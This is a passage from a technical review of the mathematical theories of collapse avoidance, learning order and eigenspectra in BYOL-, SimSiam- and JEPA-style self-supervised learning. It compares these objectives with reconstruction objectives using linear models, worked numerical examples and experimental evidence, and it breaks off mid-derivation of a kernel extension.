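The theories so far use squared distance, but BYOL and SimSiam compare vectors by cosine similarity, which ignores their length. *Implicit variance regularization in non-contrastive SSL* (Halvagal, Laborieux and Zenke, 2022) analyses the cosine case. It takes $W_a=W$ and sets the predictor by formula. The predictor has the same eigenvectors as the embeddings' correlation matrix, and each of its eigenvalues $p_m$ is a power, usually the square root, of the matching eigenvalue of that matrix. Let $\hat z_m$ be the component of an image's embedding along eigenvector $m$.

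Their derivation starts from the empirical neural tangent kernel, which converts the gradient with respect to the outputs into the actual change in the outputs. For a linear network with high-dimensional inputs whose entries are independent Gaussian numbers, different inputs are almost perpendicular. The kernel is then the identity after rescaling, and each embedding simply moves down its own gradient. With squared distance the modes separate:

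$$\frac{d\hat z_m}{dt}\propto p_m(1-p_m)\,\hat z_m .$$

Embeddings along a mode grow while the predictor eigenvalue $p_m$ is below 1 and shrink while it is above 1, so all the predictor and embedding eigenvalues go to 1. Halvagal and colleagues call this implicit variance regularisation, because the loss has the same effect as VICReg's variance penalty without including such a penalty explicitly.

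The factor $p_m$ in front acts as a learning-rate multiplier. For the square-root predictor, $p_m$ follows $dp/dt=p^2(1-p)$. A mode that starts at 0.1 takes about 13 units of time to reach 0.9, and one that starts at 0.01 takes about 106. Halvagal and colleagues designed an alternative loss, IsoLoss, to remove the multiplier.

Halvagal and colleagues' value of 1 is slightly higher than the $1/(1+\sigma^2)$ that Tian and colleagues find without weight decay. The two differ because Halvagal and colleagues average the equation for the outputs over augmentations, which cancels the noise. In the equation for the weights the noise does not cancel, because the same noise appears in the prediction and in the input that the gradient multiplies. Halvagal and colleagues' simulation could not distinguish the two predictions, because it used augmentation noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, for which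 Tian and colleagues' formula gives 0.99. The missing noise term also explains why, without a predictor, Halvagal and colleagues predict no learning at all under squared distance, while Tian and colleagues predict a slow decay at a rate set by the augmentation variance.

Cosine similarity couples the modes, because dividing by the length of the vector involves all of them. When the eigenvalues are of similar size, the growth of mode $m$ is proportional to

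$$p_m\sum_{k\neq m}p_k\,(p_k-p_m).$$

For eigenvalues of 1, 0.9 and 0.8, this gives −0.25, +0.02 and +0.23, so the largest shrinks, the smallest grows, and the middle one barely changes. The eigenvalues stop changing when all the nonzero ones are equal. Their common value depends on the starting point, since the loss does not depend on scale. The multiplier $p_m$ appears here too, so small modes catch up slowly.

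The argument covers two limits, one where the eigenvalues are nearly equal and one where a single eigenvalue dominates. In the second, the small eigenvalues rise faster than the large one falls. The evidence for the cases in between comes from simulation. In a linear network with 15 inputs and 10 outputs, the eigenvalues converged to 1 under squared distance and to a common value other than 1 under cosine similarity. Without the stop-gradient, squared distance led to collapse, while cosine similarity made the eigenvalues grow without bound.

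The theory predicts a flat final spectrum in this setting under either loss. A flat spectrum measured in a trained network would therefore not distinguish this theory from that of Barlow Twins. However, a spectrum that levels off at a value other than 1 would fit the cosine similarity loss but not the squared distance loss.

### Escape from collapse in predictive architectures

Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) have the same parts as BYOL, but hide part of the input from the online encoder instead of altering the image. *Drive vs. Decay* (De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) addresses the narrower question of which directions grow in a JEPA when training starts near zero. It holds the predictor fixed, which makes the training equations linear near the collapsed state.

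In their model the online encoder $W$ receives the input with some features masked out, and the target encoder $W_a$ receives the complete input. A second mask hides some of the target's outputs. Let $\Sigma_{\text{ctx}}$ be the covariance of the masked input, $\Sigma_{\text{cross}}$ the covariance between the complete and the masked input, and $M$ the average target mask. If these matrices share eigenvectors on the data side, and $W_p^\top W_p$ and $W_p^\top M$ share theirs on the predictor side, each mode reduces to

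$$\frac{dw}{dt}=g\,w_a-h\,w,\qquad \frac{dw_a}{dt}=\beta(w-w_a).$$

The drive $g$ comes from the target, and the decay $h$ comes from the penalty on the size of the prediction. Solutions grow as $e^{\omega t}$, where

$$\omega^2+(\beta+h)\,\omega+\beta h(1-\mu)=0,\qquad \mu=\frac gh .$$

If $\mu>1$ the last term is negative, so one value of $\omega$ is positive and the mode escapes from zero. If $\mu<1$ it collapses.

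As long as the drive has real eigenvalues, the speed $\beta$ of the moving average changes only the pace, not which of these happens. With $g=0.5$ and $h=0.19$, the growth rate is 0.31 when the target follows instantly and 0.015 when $\beta=0.01$. In the model of Tian and colleagues, by contrast, a small $\tau$ can cause collapse. They treat $\tau$ as a given number that scales the target down while weight decay shrinks the encoder's weights, whereas de Melo Costa and colleagues let the target evolve freely.

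The ratio splits into two factors,

$$\mu=\frac{c}{b}\cdot\frac{q}{r},$$

where $c$ and $b$ are eigenvalues of $\Sigma_{\text{cross}}$ and $\Sigma_{\text{ctx}}$, and $q$ and $r$ are eigenvalues of $W_p^\top M$ and $W_p^\top W_p$. The data and the masking determine $c/b$, and the predictor, together with the target mask, determines $q/r$. Multiplying the predictor by a number multiplies $q$ by that number but $r$ by its square, so a larger predictor has a smaller $\mu$.

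Suppose three features of variance 1 have a covariance matrix with eigenvalues 2, 0.7 and 0.3. Each feature stays visible with probability $m$, and the target is not masked. Then $c/b=v/(1-m+mv)$ for a direction with eigenvalue $v$. If the predictor is $\kappa$ times the identity, $q/r=1/\kappa$.

| Predictor scale $\kappa$ | Probability visible $m$ | $\mu$ for $v=2$ | $\mu$ for $v=0.7$ | $\mu$ for $v=0.3$ | Modes that escape |
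|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.22 | 1.84 | 1.36 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.67 | 1.65 | 0.92 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 3.33 | 1.49 | 0.70 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0 |

Heavier masking raises $\mu$ for the direction that the features share most strongly and lowers it for the others, because only a strong direction can be inferred from the few visible features.

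The rank of the growing part of $W$ is at most the number of data directions that take part in at least one escaping mode ($\mu>1$), and at most the number of predictor directions that do. The rest of $W$ shrinks exponentially if no $\mu$ equals exactly 1. In the second row, the predictor directions are all alike and two data directions qualify, so the bound is 2. De Melo Costa and colleagues compared the bound with the effective rank in more than 800 training runs on tabular data, and used the same analysis to design a predictor called ResidualPred.

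The bound applies to the linearised equations. Once the weights are large, the encoder and predictor change together, and $\mu$ changes with them. Treating the predictor as fixed is reasonable while the weights are close to zero, because the predictor's gradient is quadratic in the encoder's weights. De Melo Costa and colleagues prove that while the encoder grows to size $\delta$, the predictor moves by at most order $\delta^2$. The assumption of shared eigenvectors is harder to satisfy. Their inequalities avoid it, but leave a gap between the conditions that guarantee collapse and those that guarantee escape.

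Fixing the predictor in the isotropic BYOL model connects the two theories. The mode equation becomes $ds/dt=2s\,[\tau p-(1+\sigma^2)p^2-\eta]$, where $\tau p$ is the drive and $(1+\sigma^2)p^2$ is the decay. With $\tau=1$, $\sigma^2=0.25$ and no weight decay, a mode escapes if $p<0.8$, so a smaller predictor is always safer. With $\eta=0.1$, it escapes only if $p$ is between 0.117 and 0.68, the two fixed points found earlier. Below 0.117, the drive is too weak to overcome weight decay. In terms of the drive-to-decay ratio $\mu$, the condition is $\mu>1+\eta/h$, and shrinking the predictor raises the right-hand side faster than the left.

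### Linear BYOL as power iteration

Power iteration finds the leading eigenvectors of a large matrix by starting with random vectors and repeatedly multiplying them by the matrix, while keeping them from all turning into the same vector. *Spectral Ghost in Representation Learning* (Dai, Li and Schuurmans, 2026) shows that BYOL with a linear predictor and squared distance performs power iteration if each update solves its least-squares problem exactly.

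The role of the matrix belongs to an operator $T$, which replaces a function of one view by its expected value on the other: $(Tf)(x)=\mathbb E[f(x')\mid x]$. Its eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1, and a function whose value survives augmentation well has an eigenvalue near 1. The constant function has eigenvalue exactly 1. Each round of the idealised algorithm has two steps:

1. With the encoder $f_t$ fixed, find the matrix $\Lambda$ for which $\Lambda f_t(x)$ best predicts $f_t(x')$.
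2. With $\Lambda$ and the target $f_t(x')$ fixed, find the new encoder for which $\Lambda f_{t+1}(x)$ best predicts that target.

The best prediction of $f_t(x')$ from $x$ is $Tf_t$, so the second step gives $f_{t+1}=\Lambda^{-1}Tf_t$. Applying $T$ strengthens the leading eigenfunctions relative to the others, and the inverse of the predictor, $\Lambda^{-1}$, rescales the outputs so that they don't all become the top eigenfunction. Dai and colleagues prove that a $d$-dimensional encoder converges to the space spanned by the top $d$ eigenfunctions, with an error proportional to $(\lambda_{d+1}/\lambda_d)^t$ after $t$ rounds. The proof requires a gap between $\lambda_d$ and $\lambda_{d+1}$ and an initial encoder that overlaps with each of the top $d$ eigenfunctions.

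The predictor ends up with the eigenvalues of $T$. Any basis of the top space is a fixed point, including one that stretches some directions and squeezes others, so the embeddings' spectrum depends on the starting encoder. Tian and colleagues found that the spectrum is similarly undetermined without weight decay, where $p$ has a definite end point but $s$ does not.

For Gaussian data and a linear encoder, the eigenvalues of $T$ are the ratios $a/(a+e)$ that the trained predictor reaches. But the proof allows any encoder, and a flexible one need not learn the same functions as a linear one. If the ratios along two directions $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 0.8 and 0.29, a linear encoder learns $x_1$ and then $x_2$. A flexible encoder can also use polynomials of $x_1$, whose eigenvalues are the higher powers of 0.8. Four of these (0.64, 0.51, 0.41 and 0.33) exceed 0.29, so $x_2$ comes seventh, counting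 the constant. The learned functions therefore depend on the encoder as well as on the data and the augmentation.

The exact updates also differ from real training. When Tian and colleagues replaced the trained linear predictor with the optimal one at every step, accuracy on STL-10 was 40.7%, compared with 74% to 75% for gradient descent. In their model, this happens because the encoder fails to grow when the predictor learns too fast. The idealised algorithm avoids the problem because it also sets the encoder to its optimum in each round, which gradient descent does not do.

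### How the predictions compare

| Theory | Data | Predictor | Which modes survive | Order of learning | Final embedding spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues, main model | Isotropic | Trained, symmetric | Those that start above the threshold | Set by starting size | Two levels with weight decay |
| Wang and colleagues | Equal data variance, unequal augmentation | Set by formula | Directions that resist augmentation | All surviving modes together | Flat over the survivors |
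| Halvagal and colleagues | Independent Gaussian inputs | Set by formula | All nonzero modes | Larger eigenvalues converge faster | All 1, or all equal |
| De Melo Costa and colleagues | Unequal, with shared eigenvectors | Fixed | Those with $\mu>1$ | Growth rates near zero only | An upper bound on rank |
| Dai and colleagues | Any | Solved exactly | Top $d$ eigenfunctions | None among the top $d$ | Depends on the start |

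The predicted spectrum depends on whether the predictor is trained or set by formula. In SimSiam with squared distance, no weight decay and small initial weights, a trained predictor with $\alpha_p=1$ keeps $w_p=w$, which gives a cross-view embedding eigenvalue of $a^3/(a+e)^2$. Setting the predictor to the square root of the embeddings' cross-view correlation matrix instead gives $(a/(a+e))^2$.

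| Data variance $a$ | Augmentation variance $e$ | Eigenvalue, trained predictor | Eigenvalue, predictor set by formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.008 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |

With the trained predictor, a faint direction stays faint even when augmentation doesn't change it. With the formula, the spectrum depends only on how well augmentation preserves each direction, so the faint but stable direction in the last row has the largest eigenvalue of the three.

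## Predicting latent representations or inputs with deep linear encoders

Most of the linear models above have single-layer encoders, and none predicts the input itself, as a masked autoencoder (MAE) does. In *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features*, Littwin, Saremi and colleagues (2024) solve a model whose encoder can have any number of linear layers. They compare training it to predict a representation, as in a JEPA, with training it to predict the input. JEPAs are often said to ignore unpredictable detail that a reconstruction loss forces a network to encode, and the model offers a mechanism for this.

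### Two equations that differ in one exponent

The data are pairs $(x,y)$ with mean zero, for example the visible and hidden parts of an image, or two consecutive video frames. The encoder is a product of $L$ square matrices, $W=W_L\cdots W_1$. One more matrix, $W_p$, sits on top of it and acts as the predictor in the JEPA and as the decoder in the MAE. The losses are

$$L_{\text{JEPA}}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\lVert W_pWx-\mathrm{sg}(Wy)\rVert^2,\qquad L_{\text{MAE}}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\lVert W_pWx-y\rVert^2 .$$

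The JEPA target comes from the current encoder under stop-gradient, as in SimSiam.

Each coordinate of the data is a separate feature with two parameters. The feature covariance $\lambda$ is the covariance between the feature's value in $x$ and its value in $y$. The regression coefficient $\rho$ is the slope of the best linear prediction of $y$ from $x$, which equals $\lambda$ divided by the feature's variance in $x$. For two views with data variance $a$ and augmentation variance $e$, $\lambda=a$ and $\rho=a/(a+e)$. A feature with $a=4$ and $e=12$ has $\lambda=4$ and $\rho=0.25$, while one with $a=1$ and $e=0.1$ has a smaller covariance, $\lambda=1$, but a larger regression coefficient, $\rho\approx0.91$.

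Littwin and colleagues assume that the covariance matrix of $x$ and the cross-covariance matrix of $x$ and $y$ are both diagonal with positive entries, so each feature of $x$ helps predict only the matching feature of $y$. They also start every weight matrix at $\epsilon^{1/L}$ times an orthogonal matrix, with $\epsilon$ small, and choose $W_p$ so that the features stay separate.

Under these assumptions, each feature has a single weight $\omega$, which is the same in every layer of the encoder and in $W_p$, and remains so throughout training. The encoder's total weight on the feature is $w=\omega^L$. In the JEPA, the prediction is $\omega\cdot wx$ and the target is $wy$, and in the MAE the target is $y$. The gradients are

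$$\text{JEPA:}\quad \frac{d\omega}{dt}=\lambda\,\omega^{2L}\Big(1-\frac{\omega}{\rho}\Big),\qquad \text{MAE:}\quad \frac{d\omega}{dt}=\lambda\,\omega^{L}\Big(1-\frac{\omega^{L+1}}{\rho}\Big).$$

Rewriting them in terms of $w$, and absorbing a factor of $L$ into the unit of time, gives the paper's main result:

$$\text{JEPA:}\quad \frac{dw}{dt}=\lambda w^{3-1/L}-\frac{\lambda}{\rho}w^3,\qquad \text{MAE:}\quad \frac{dw}{dt}=\lambda w^{2-1/L}-\frac{\lambda}{\rho}w^3 .$$

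The extra power of $w$ in the first JEPA term comes from the target, which is small while the encoder is small. With $L=1$, the JEPA equation is the same as Tian and colleagues' SimSiam equation for unequal directions without weight decay. An MAE with infinitely many layers also follows this equation.

### Final weights

Growth stops when the brackets in the equations for $\omega$ reach zero. In the JEPA this happens at $\omega=\rho$, so the encoder's weight ends at

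$$w_{\text{JEPA}}=\rho^L .$$

The encoder's scale appears in both the prediction and the target, so it cancels, and the predictor alone has to supply the regression coefficient. Every encoder layer has the same weight as the predictor, so the encoder multiplies $\rho$ by itself $L$ times. In the MAE, the encoder and decoder together have to supply one factor of $\rho$. They share it equally among $L+1$ matrices, which leaves the encoder with

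$$w_{\text{MAE}}=\rho^{L/(L+1)} .$$

For an encoder with five layers and inputs of variance 1:

| $\rho$ | JEPA weight $\rho^5$ | MAE weight $\rho^{5/6}$ | JEPA embedding variance | MAE embedding variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.84 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 0.74 | 0.028 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.001 | 0.31 |
| 0.3 | 0.002 | 0.37 | 0.000006 | 0.13 |

The JEPA thus has a much steeper eigenspectrum, and adding layers makes it steeper. At large depth, only the feature with the largest $\rho$ keeps a sizeable weight. The embedding variance of a JEPA feature is $\lambda\rho^{2L-1}$ in general, so the exponent of $\rho$ grows with depth while that of $\lambda$ stays at 1.

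These values depend on the training path as well as the loss. If the weights start small and the predictor learns $\alpha_p$ times as fast as the encoder, each encoder layer ends at $\rho/\sqrt{\alpha_p}$, which shrinks the weights of all features by the same factor.

*The Content-Geometry Tradeoff in World Models* (2026) reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion about noise. It also studies a linear encoder, but keeps the predictor optimal throughout training. With stop-gradient, the target's variance is constant during an update, so the loss does not penalise noise directions. Without it, the loss penalises target variance that the predictor cannot explain.

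The two results are compatible. If the predictor already equals $\rho$, the bracket in the JEPA gradient is zero, and the encoder's weight on the feature does not change, however noisy the feature is. In Littwin and colleagues' model, noisy features end up small because the encoder and predictor grow together from small weights and stop growing sooner when $\rho$ is low. Noise avoidance is therefore a bias of this training procedure, and it may not appear if the predictor is trained much faster or the weights start large.

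### When $\rho$ changes the order of learning

Littwin and colleagues define the critical time as the time a feature's weight takes to reach a fixed fraction of its final value. For small $\epsilon$, they find

$$t_{\text{JEPA}}=\frac1\lambda\sum_{n=1}^{2L-1}\frac{L}{n\,\rho^{\,2L-n-1}\,\epsilon^{n/L}}+O(\log\epsilon),\qquad t_{\text{MAE}}=\frac{L}{\lambda(L-1)\,\epsilon^{(L-1)/L}}+O(1),$$

where the MAE formula requires at least two layers. With one layer, the MAE takes a time of about $|\log\epsilon|/\lambda$, the same kind of logarithm as in the linear Barlow Twins model.

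The largest term in the JEPA sum is the last one, with $n=2L-1$. In that term the power of $\rho$ is zero, so it depends on the data only through $\lambda$, as the MAE's leading term does. The regression coefficient first appears in the next term, which is smaller by a factor of order $\epsilon^{1/L}$. For two features with the same $\lambda$ and with $\rho<\rho'$, the ratio of critical times is

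$$\frac{t_{\text{JEPA}}(\rho)}{t_{\text{JEPA}}(\rho')}=1+\frac{2L-1}{2L-2}\Big(\frac1\rho-\frac1{\rho'}\Big)\epsilon^{1/L}+\dots$$

As $\epsilon$ goes to zero, the ratio goes to 1. In that limit, $\lambda$ sets the order of critical times in a JEPA, as it does in an MAE, unless two features have exactly equal $\lambda$. A reversal by this route therefore requires initial weights of finite size.

The equations for $\omega$ show why depth matters. The JEPA's bracket contains $\omega$, the weight of a single layer, which can be fairly large even when the whole encoder's weight is tiny. With five layers and $\epsilon=10^{-5}$, each layer's weight starts at 0.1, which cuts the initial growth rate by 20% for a feature with $\rho=0.5$ but by only 11% for one with $\rho=0.9$. The MAE's bracket contains $\omega^{L+1}$, which starts at $10^{-6}$.

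Suppose feature A has $\rho=0.5$ and feature B has $\rho=0.9$, but A has the larger covariance. Integrating the JEPA equation for five layers gives the largest ratio $\lambda_A/\lambda_B$ at which B still reaches half its final weight first:

| Starting encoder weight $\epsilon$ | Starting weight per layer | Largest $\lambda_A/\lambda_B$ that $\rho$ can overcome |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-10}$ | 0.01 | 1.01 |
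| $10^{-5}$ | 0.1 | 1.13 |
| 0.00032 | 0.2 | 1.38 |
| 0.0024 | 0.3 | 1.86 |

When the starting weights are very small, $\rho$ does little more than break ties, but when they are moderate it can outweigh a covariance almost twice as large. Practical runs probably start with moderate weights, because a JEPA takes extremely long to escape from very small ones. By the leading terms, a five-layer JEPA needs about $4/(9\epsilon)$ times as long as the MAE, or 44,000 times at $\epsilon=10^{-5}$. The formulas stop applying when the network is too deep for a given $\epsilon$. With 20 layers and $\epsilon=10^{-5}$, each layer starts at 0.56, above feature A's final value of 0.5, so feature A's weight shrinks from the start.

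The order can also appear reversed for a second reason, even as $\epsilon$ goes to zero. Before stating the theory, Littwin and colleagues say that an encoder has learned a feature if its weight on the feature is large. Suppose $\lambda_A$ is twice $\lambda_B$ and the starting weights are tiny. In the JEPA, A rises first but only to 0.03, and B rises later to 0.59. If a feature counts as learned when its weight passes 0.1, the JEPA learns B and never learns A. In the MAE, A rises first to 0.56 and B follows to 0.92, so the order is clear under either definition.

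### Simulations and two models of data

Littwin and colleagues integrated both equations numerically for a five-layer encoder. When all features had $\rho=1$, those with larger $\lambda$ grew first under both objectives. When all had $\lambda=1$, the JEPA learned features with larger $\rho$ first, while the MAE learned them all at the same time. When features with larger $\lambda$ had smaller $\rho$, the two objectives learned them in opposite orders. In runs with equal $\lambda$ and two, five, six and seven layers, the JEPA's learning times spread further apart with depth, but the MAE's did not.

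They then replaced the orthogonal, aligned starting weights with a standard random initialisation and trained five-layer linear networks of width 100 by stochastic gradient descent for 5,000 steps, each on 1,000 fresh Gaussian samples. When $\lambda$ and $\rho$ rose together, both objectives learned features in the same order. When they moved in opposite directions, the MAE kept its order and the JEPA's reversed completely. So the reversal does not depend on the special starting weights or on gradient flow. But these networks did not start from very small weights, and the plots track the size of the encoder's weight on each feature, so lower final weights probably account for part of the effect. The data also still had diagonal covariances.

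Two simple models of data show when $\lambda$ and $\rho$ can disagree. The first is a video in which fixed images flicker, each with its own brightness over time, and each with its own level of pixel noise. Here $x$ is one frame and $y$ is the next. If image $v$ has squared length $\lVert v\rVert^2$, a correlation $\gamma$ between its brightness in successive frames, and noise variance $s^2$, then

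$$\lambda=\gamma\lVert v\rVert^2,\qquad \rho=\frac{\gamma\lVert v\rVert^2}{s^2+\lVert v\rVert^2}.$$

Noise lowers $\rho$ but does not change $\lambda$. Littwin and colleagues give an example with two images, one with $\gamma=0.99$ and a noise standard deviation of 1, and the other with $\gamma=0.95$ and a noise standard deviation of 0.5. If both images have unit length, the first has $\lambda=0.99$ and $\rho=0.50$, and the second has $\lambda=0.95$ and $\rho=0.76$. By the critical-time formula, a five-layer JEPA learns the second image first if each layer starts above about 0.05. Littwin and colleagues checked that $\lambda$ and $\rho$ measured in simulated videos approach their predicted values as the videos get longer.

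The second model is closer to how engineers train I-JEPA and masked autoencoders. Each input number is visible with probability $f$, and $y$ consists of the hidden numbers. The data are a sum of random patterns plus noise. Let $u$ be the amount by which a pattern's variance exceeds the average pattern's, and let $c$ be the average pattern variance plus the noise variance. In the limit of high dimension,

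$$\lambda=f(1-f)\,u,\qquad \rho=\frac{(1-f)\,u}{c+fu}.$$

Littwin and colleagues note that the masking ratio does not affect the order of learning. Both $\lambda$ and $\rho$ increase with $u$, so they always rank the patterns in the same order. Masking alone therefore does not reverse the order in this model, and the two objectives differ only in timing and final weights. The theorem excludes patterns with below-average variance because their $\lambda$ is negative.

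The paper acknowledges that its assumption of diagonal covariances may be stronger than its assumption about the starting weights, and that data of interest probably depart from it significantly. It leaves nonlinear networks and more general data to later work.

### A comparison without training dynamics

*Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim et al., 2025) compares the same two approaches by solving for the minimum of each loss, without analysing how training reaches it. The encoder is a single matrix with $k$ outputs, where $k$ is smaller than the input dimension. The reconstruction model predicts the original input from an augmented copy. The joint-embedding model is trained to produce matching outputs for two augmented copies of an input. To prevent collapse, the second-moment matrix of its outputs is constrained to equal the identity.

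When the augmentation is additive noise and all the covariance matrices share eigenvectors, the joint-embedding model keeps the $k$ directions with the largest $\rho$, while the reconstruction model keeps the $k$ directions with the largest product $\lambda\rho$. A high-variance direction can therefore displace a more predictable one under reconstruction but not under joint embedding. Unlike the result for the critical times, this one doesn't require taking a limit, because the bottleneck forces each model to drop some directions.

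Van Assel and colleagues ask how much augmentation is needed to remove irrelevant features. Take one useful direction with data variance 1 and augmentation variance 0.5, and one irrelevant direction that competes with it for a single output. The irrelevant direction loses if the augmentation variance along it exceeds the following values:

| Data variance of the irrelevant direction | Needed for joint embedding | Needed for reconstruction |
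|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 20 |
| 16 | 8 | 368 |

Reconstruction is safer when the irrelevant features are weaker than the useful ones, since it ignores them without help from the augmentation, and joint embedding is safer when they are stronger. Van Assel and colleagues prove this in general, with a gap between the two cases when there are many directions. They also prove that more unlabelled data cannot make up for augmentation that misses the irrelevant features, whereas in supervised learning more labelled data can.

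Both theories predict that $\rho$ matters more when the model predicts in latent space, but they predict different spectra. Van Assel and colleagues' constraint makes every kept direction equally large, whatever its $\rho$, while Littwin and colleagues' JEPA has a steep spectrum. For reconstruction, the loss in Van Assel and colleagues' model allows any invertible transformation of the encoder's output, so it does not determine a spectrum. In the MAE model, the balanced starting weights determine the spectrum.

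A test on synthetic data shows how much a bottleneck can contribute. *VJEPA* (2026) introduced a linear "noisy TV" system, in which 20 observed numbers mix four signal variables, four distractor variables and some noise. The distractors are large but predictable. *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?* (Potapov, Shcherbakov and Kravchenko, 2026) trained several models with four outputs on a similar system, where each distractor has a correlation of 0.9 between consecutive steps, and measured how well a linear readout recovered the signal.

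As the distractors grew, the score of a variational autoencoder (an autoencoder that adds noise to its code) fell to almost zero, below that of a random projection, while the JEPA's stayed high. The first four components of a principal component analysis, which is also based on reconstruction, did about as badly as the autoencoder, but components five to eight recovered the signal better than the JEPA did. Potapov and colleagues then built an autoencoder with extra outputs and a trained gate that selects the four most predictable ones, and it matched or beat the JEPA at most noise levels. So reconstruction with four outputs failed largely because the distractors filled them.

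The experiment does not directly test Littwin and colleagues' equations, because the signal variables rotate into one another over time. The covariance between successive observations is therefore not symmetric, and no choice of axes makes it diagonal.

### Features that predict one another

Diagonal covariances rule out a common situation, in which one feature is hard to predict but helps predict another. *Predictive Closure* (Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg, 2026) gives the example of a traffic light and a cyclist. If the light changes at random, nothing in the current frame predicts its next colour, so its $\rho$ is zero. But its current colour predicts whether the cyclist will ride or stop.

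Levy and colleagues study JEPAs that prevent collapse with a regulariser, an extra loss term that pushes the embeddings towards a fixed distribution, in place of stop-gradient. They argue that this fixes the total information, or entropy, that the embedding can hold. Among the sets of features that have exactly this entropy, they prove that an ideally trained encoder represents one that maximises

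$$I\big(Y_t(S);\,Y_{t+1}(S)\big),$$

the mutual information between the current and next values of the features in the set $S$. Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one quantity reveals about another. They call the best set the predictive closure.

For example, suppose an embedding has room for two of three binary features. The light L is a fresh coin toss at every step, and the cyclist C copies the previous value of L. The third feature, N, is also a fresh coin toss at every step, and it affects nothing. None of the three predicts its own next value, so ranking them one at a time cannot separate them. But the current values of L and C together give one bit of information about their next values, because the next C equals the current L. The pairs containing N give no information about their own next values. The encoder therefore keeps L and C.

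If features evolve independently, the best set consists of the most predictable features, which agrees with the earlier theories. The theorem concerns only the minimum of the loss, so it does not give an order of learning, a critical time or a final spectrum. It also requires an ideal encoder and predictor.

Levy and colleagues tested the idea in trained JEPAs with three-dimensional embeddings, on collages of CIFAR-10 photographs. In the first experiment, each frame showed two photographs and a red or green light. One photograph changed at each step, and with probability $q$ the light determined which one. The light's next colour was always random, so increasing $q$ did not make it easier to predict, but a classifier could read the light's colour from the embedding more accurately. A linear predictor could not use the relationship between the light and the photographs, because they interact.

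In the second experiment, two pairs of photographs competed to be represented in the embedding. Making one pair more predictable weakened the representation of the other, whose behaviour had not changed. In the third, a pair competed with a cycle of 2, 4, 8 or 16 photographs that predicted one another. The cycle's photographs became harder to read from the embedding as the cycle got longer. With a cycle of 16, the pair was better represented than the cycle in all three training runs.

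These results limit what we can infer from Littwin and colleagues' model. A JEPA will suppress a feature with a low regression coefficient only if that feature does not help predict others. However, the experiments don't test the effect of depth, and the encoders' regulariser prevents collapse in a different way. For methods with that kind of regulariser, *Understanding Feature Learning Dynamics in Isotropic Regularizers via BHEP Statistics* derives separate eigenvalue equations, in which the leading features saturate early and leave little driving force for the rest. This also produces stepwise learning, but by a different mechanism.

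### Evidence from nonlinear networks

Researchers have tested the broad claim that JEPAs drop noisy features in nonlinear networks, with mixed results. They have not tested the specific mechanism.

Littwin and colleagues made the first comparison themselves, training vision transformers with I-JEPA and MAE on 64 by 64 pixel ImageNet images with the same style of masking. They also made two filtered copies, one keeping the principal components that account for the top 75% of the pixel variance and the other keeping those that account for the remaining 25%. At several points in training, they measured how similar each network's representation of the full images was to its representation of the filtered ones. I-JEPA's similarity was higher for the low-variance images throughout, and MAE's was higher for the high-variance images.

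This fits the idea that reconstruction favours high-variance directions. But Littwin and colleagues did not measure $\lambda$ or $\rho$, and a low-variance direction need not have a high $\rho$. For example, the faint, fast-changing details of an image may be its least predictable part.

Van Assel and colleagues tested robustness by corrupting images from a 100-class subset of ImageNet and measuring the accuracy of a linear classifier on the representations. From the mildest corruption to the most severe, accuracy fell by an average of 25.1% for MAE, 12.4% for BYOL and 10.5% for DINO, a joint-embedding method in which one network learns to match the outputs of a moving-average copy of itself. On pixelated images, MAE fell from 64.9% to 46.8% and DINO from 68.7% to 60.2%. The comparison between MAE and DINO is cleaner because both used vision transformers, while BYOL used a ResNet. It supports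 the advice to use joint embedding when irrelevant variation is strong, but it does not show which directions the networks kept.

More targeted experiments plant a feature whose predictability the researcher controls. Pendharkar (2026) compared six training objectives in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, using a feature that the agent could not influence but needed to choose the right action. With every predictive objective trained without rewards, this feature could be recovered only at near-chance accuracy, while a version trained with rewards kept it. Levy and colleagues point out that the feature was a visual cue redrawn at each step, so it was unpredictable and did not help predict anything else in the image. Both their theory and the single-feature theories would therefore predict that it is dropped.

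In a 2022 study by Sobal and colleagues, a JEPA represented a moving object better when the background changed at random between frames than when it stayed fixed. A random background has $\rho=0$, while a fixed one has $\rho=1$, the highest value any feature of constant variance can have. The bias against noise is therefore also a bias towards static features, a weakness that Littwin and colleagues also mention.

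Together, these studies show that trained JEPAs often drop features that are unpredictable and unrelated to the rest of the input, but can keep unpredictable features that help predict others. A limited embedding size would explain the first result without training dynamics. Testing the dynamics would require planting independent features with known $\lambda$ and $\rho$ in the inputs of a nonlinear JEPA, making the embedding large enough to hold them all, and checking whether encoder depth and initialization scale change the learning order as the equations predict.

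## Wide nonlinear networks treated as kernel methods

The exact solution of the linear Barlow Twins model may also apply to very wide networks, which are nearly linear in their weights but can learn nonlinear functions of an image. Simon and colleagues worked out this extension.

### The solution in terms of a kernel

In the linear approximation around the starting weights $\theta_0$, the gradient $\phi(x)=\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$ replaces the pixels as the model's input. The matrix $\Gamma$ then has one row for every weight in the network, often millions. The solution does not require $\Gamma$ because it depends only on the inner products $\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')$, which are the values of the neural tangent kernel (NTK), $K(x,x')$.

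List all $2n$ views, first $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and then their partners $x_1',\dots,x_n'$, and let $\tilde K$ be the $2n\times2n$ matrix of kernel values between them. If the rows of $\Phi$ are the gradients of these views, then

$$\tilde K=\Phi\Phi^\top,\qquad \Gamma=\frac1{2n}\Phi^\top P\,\Phi,$$

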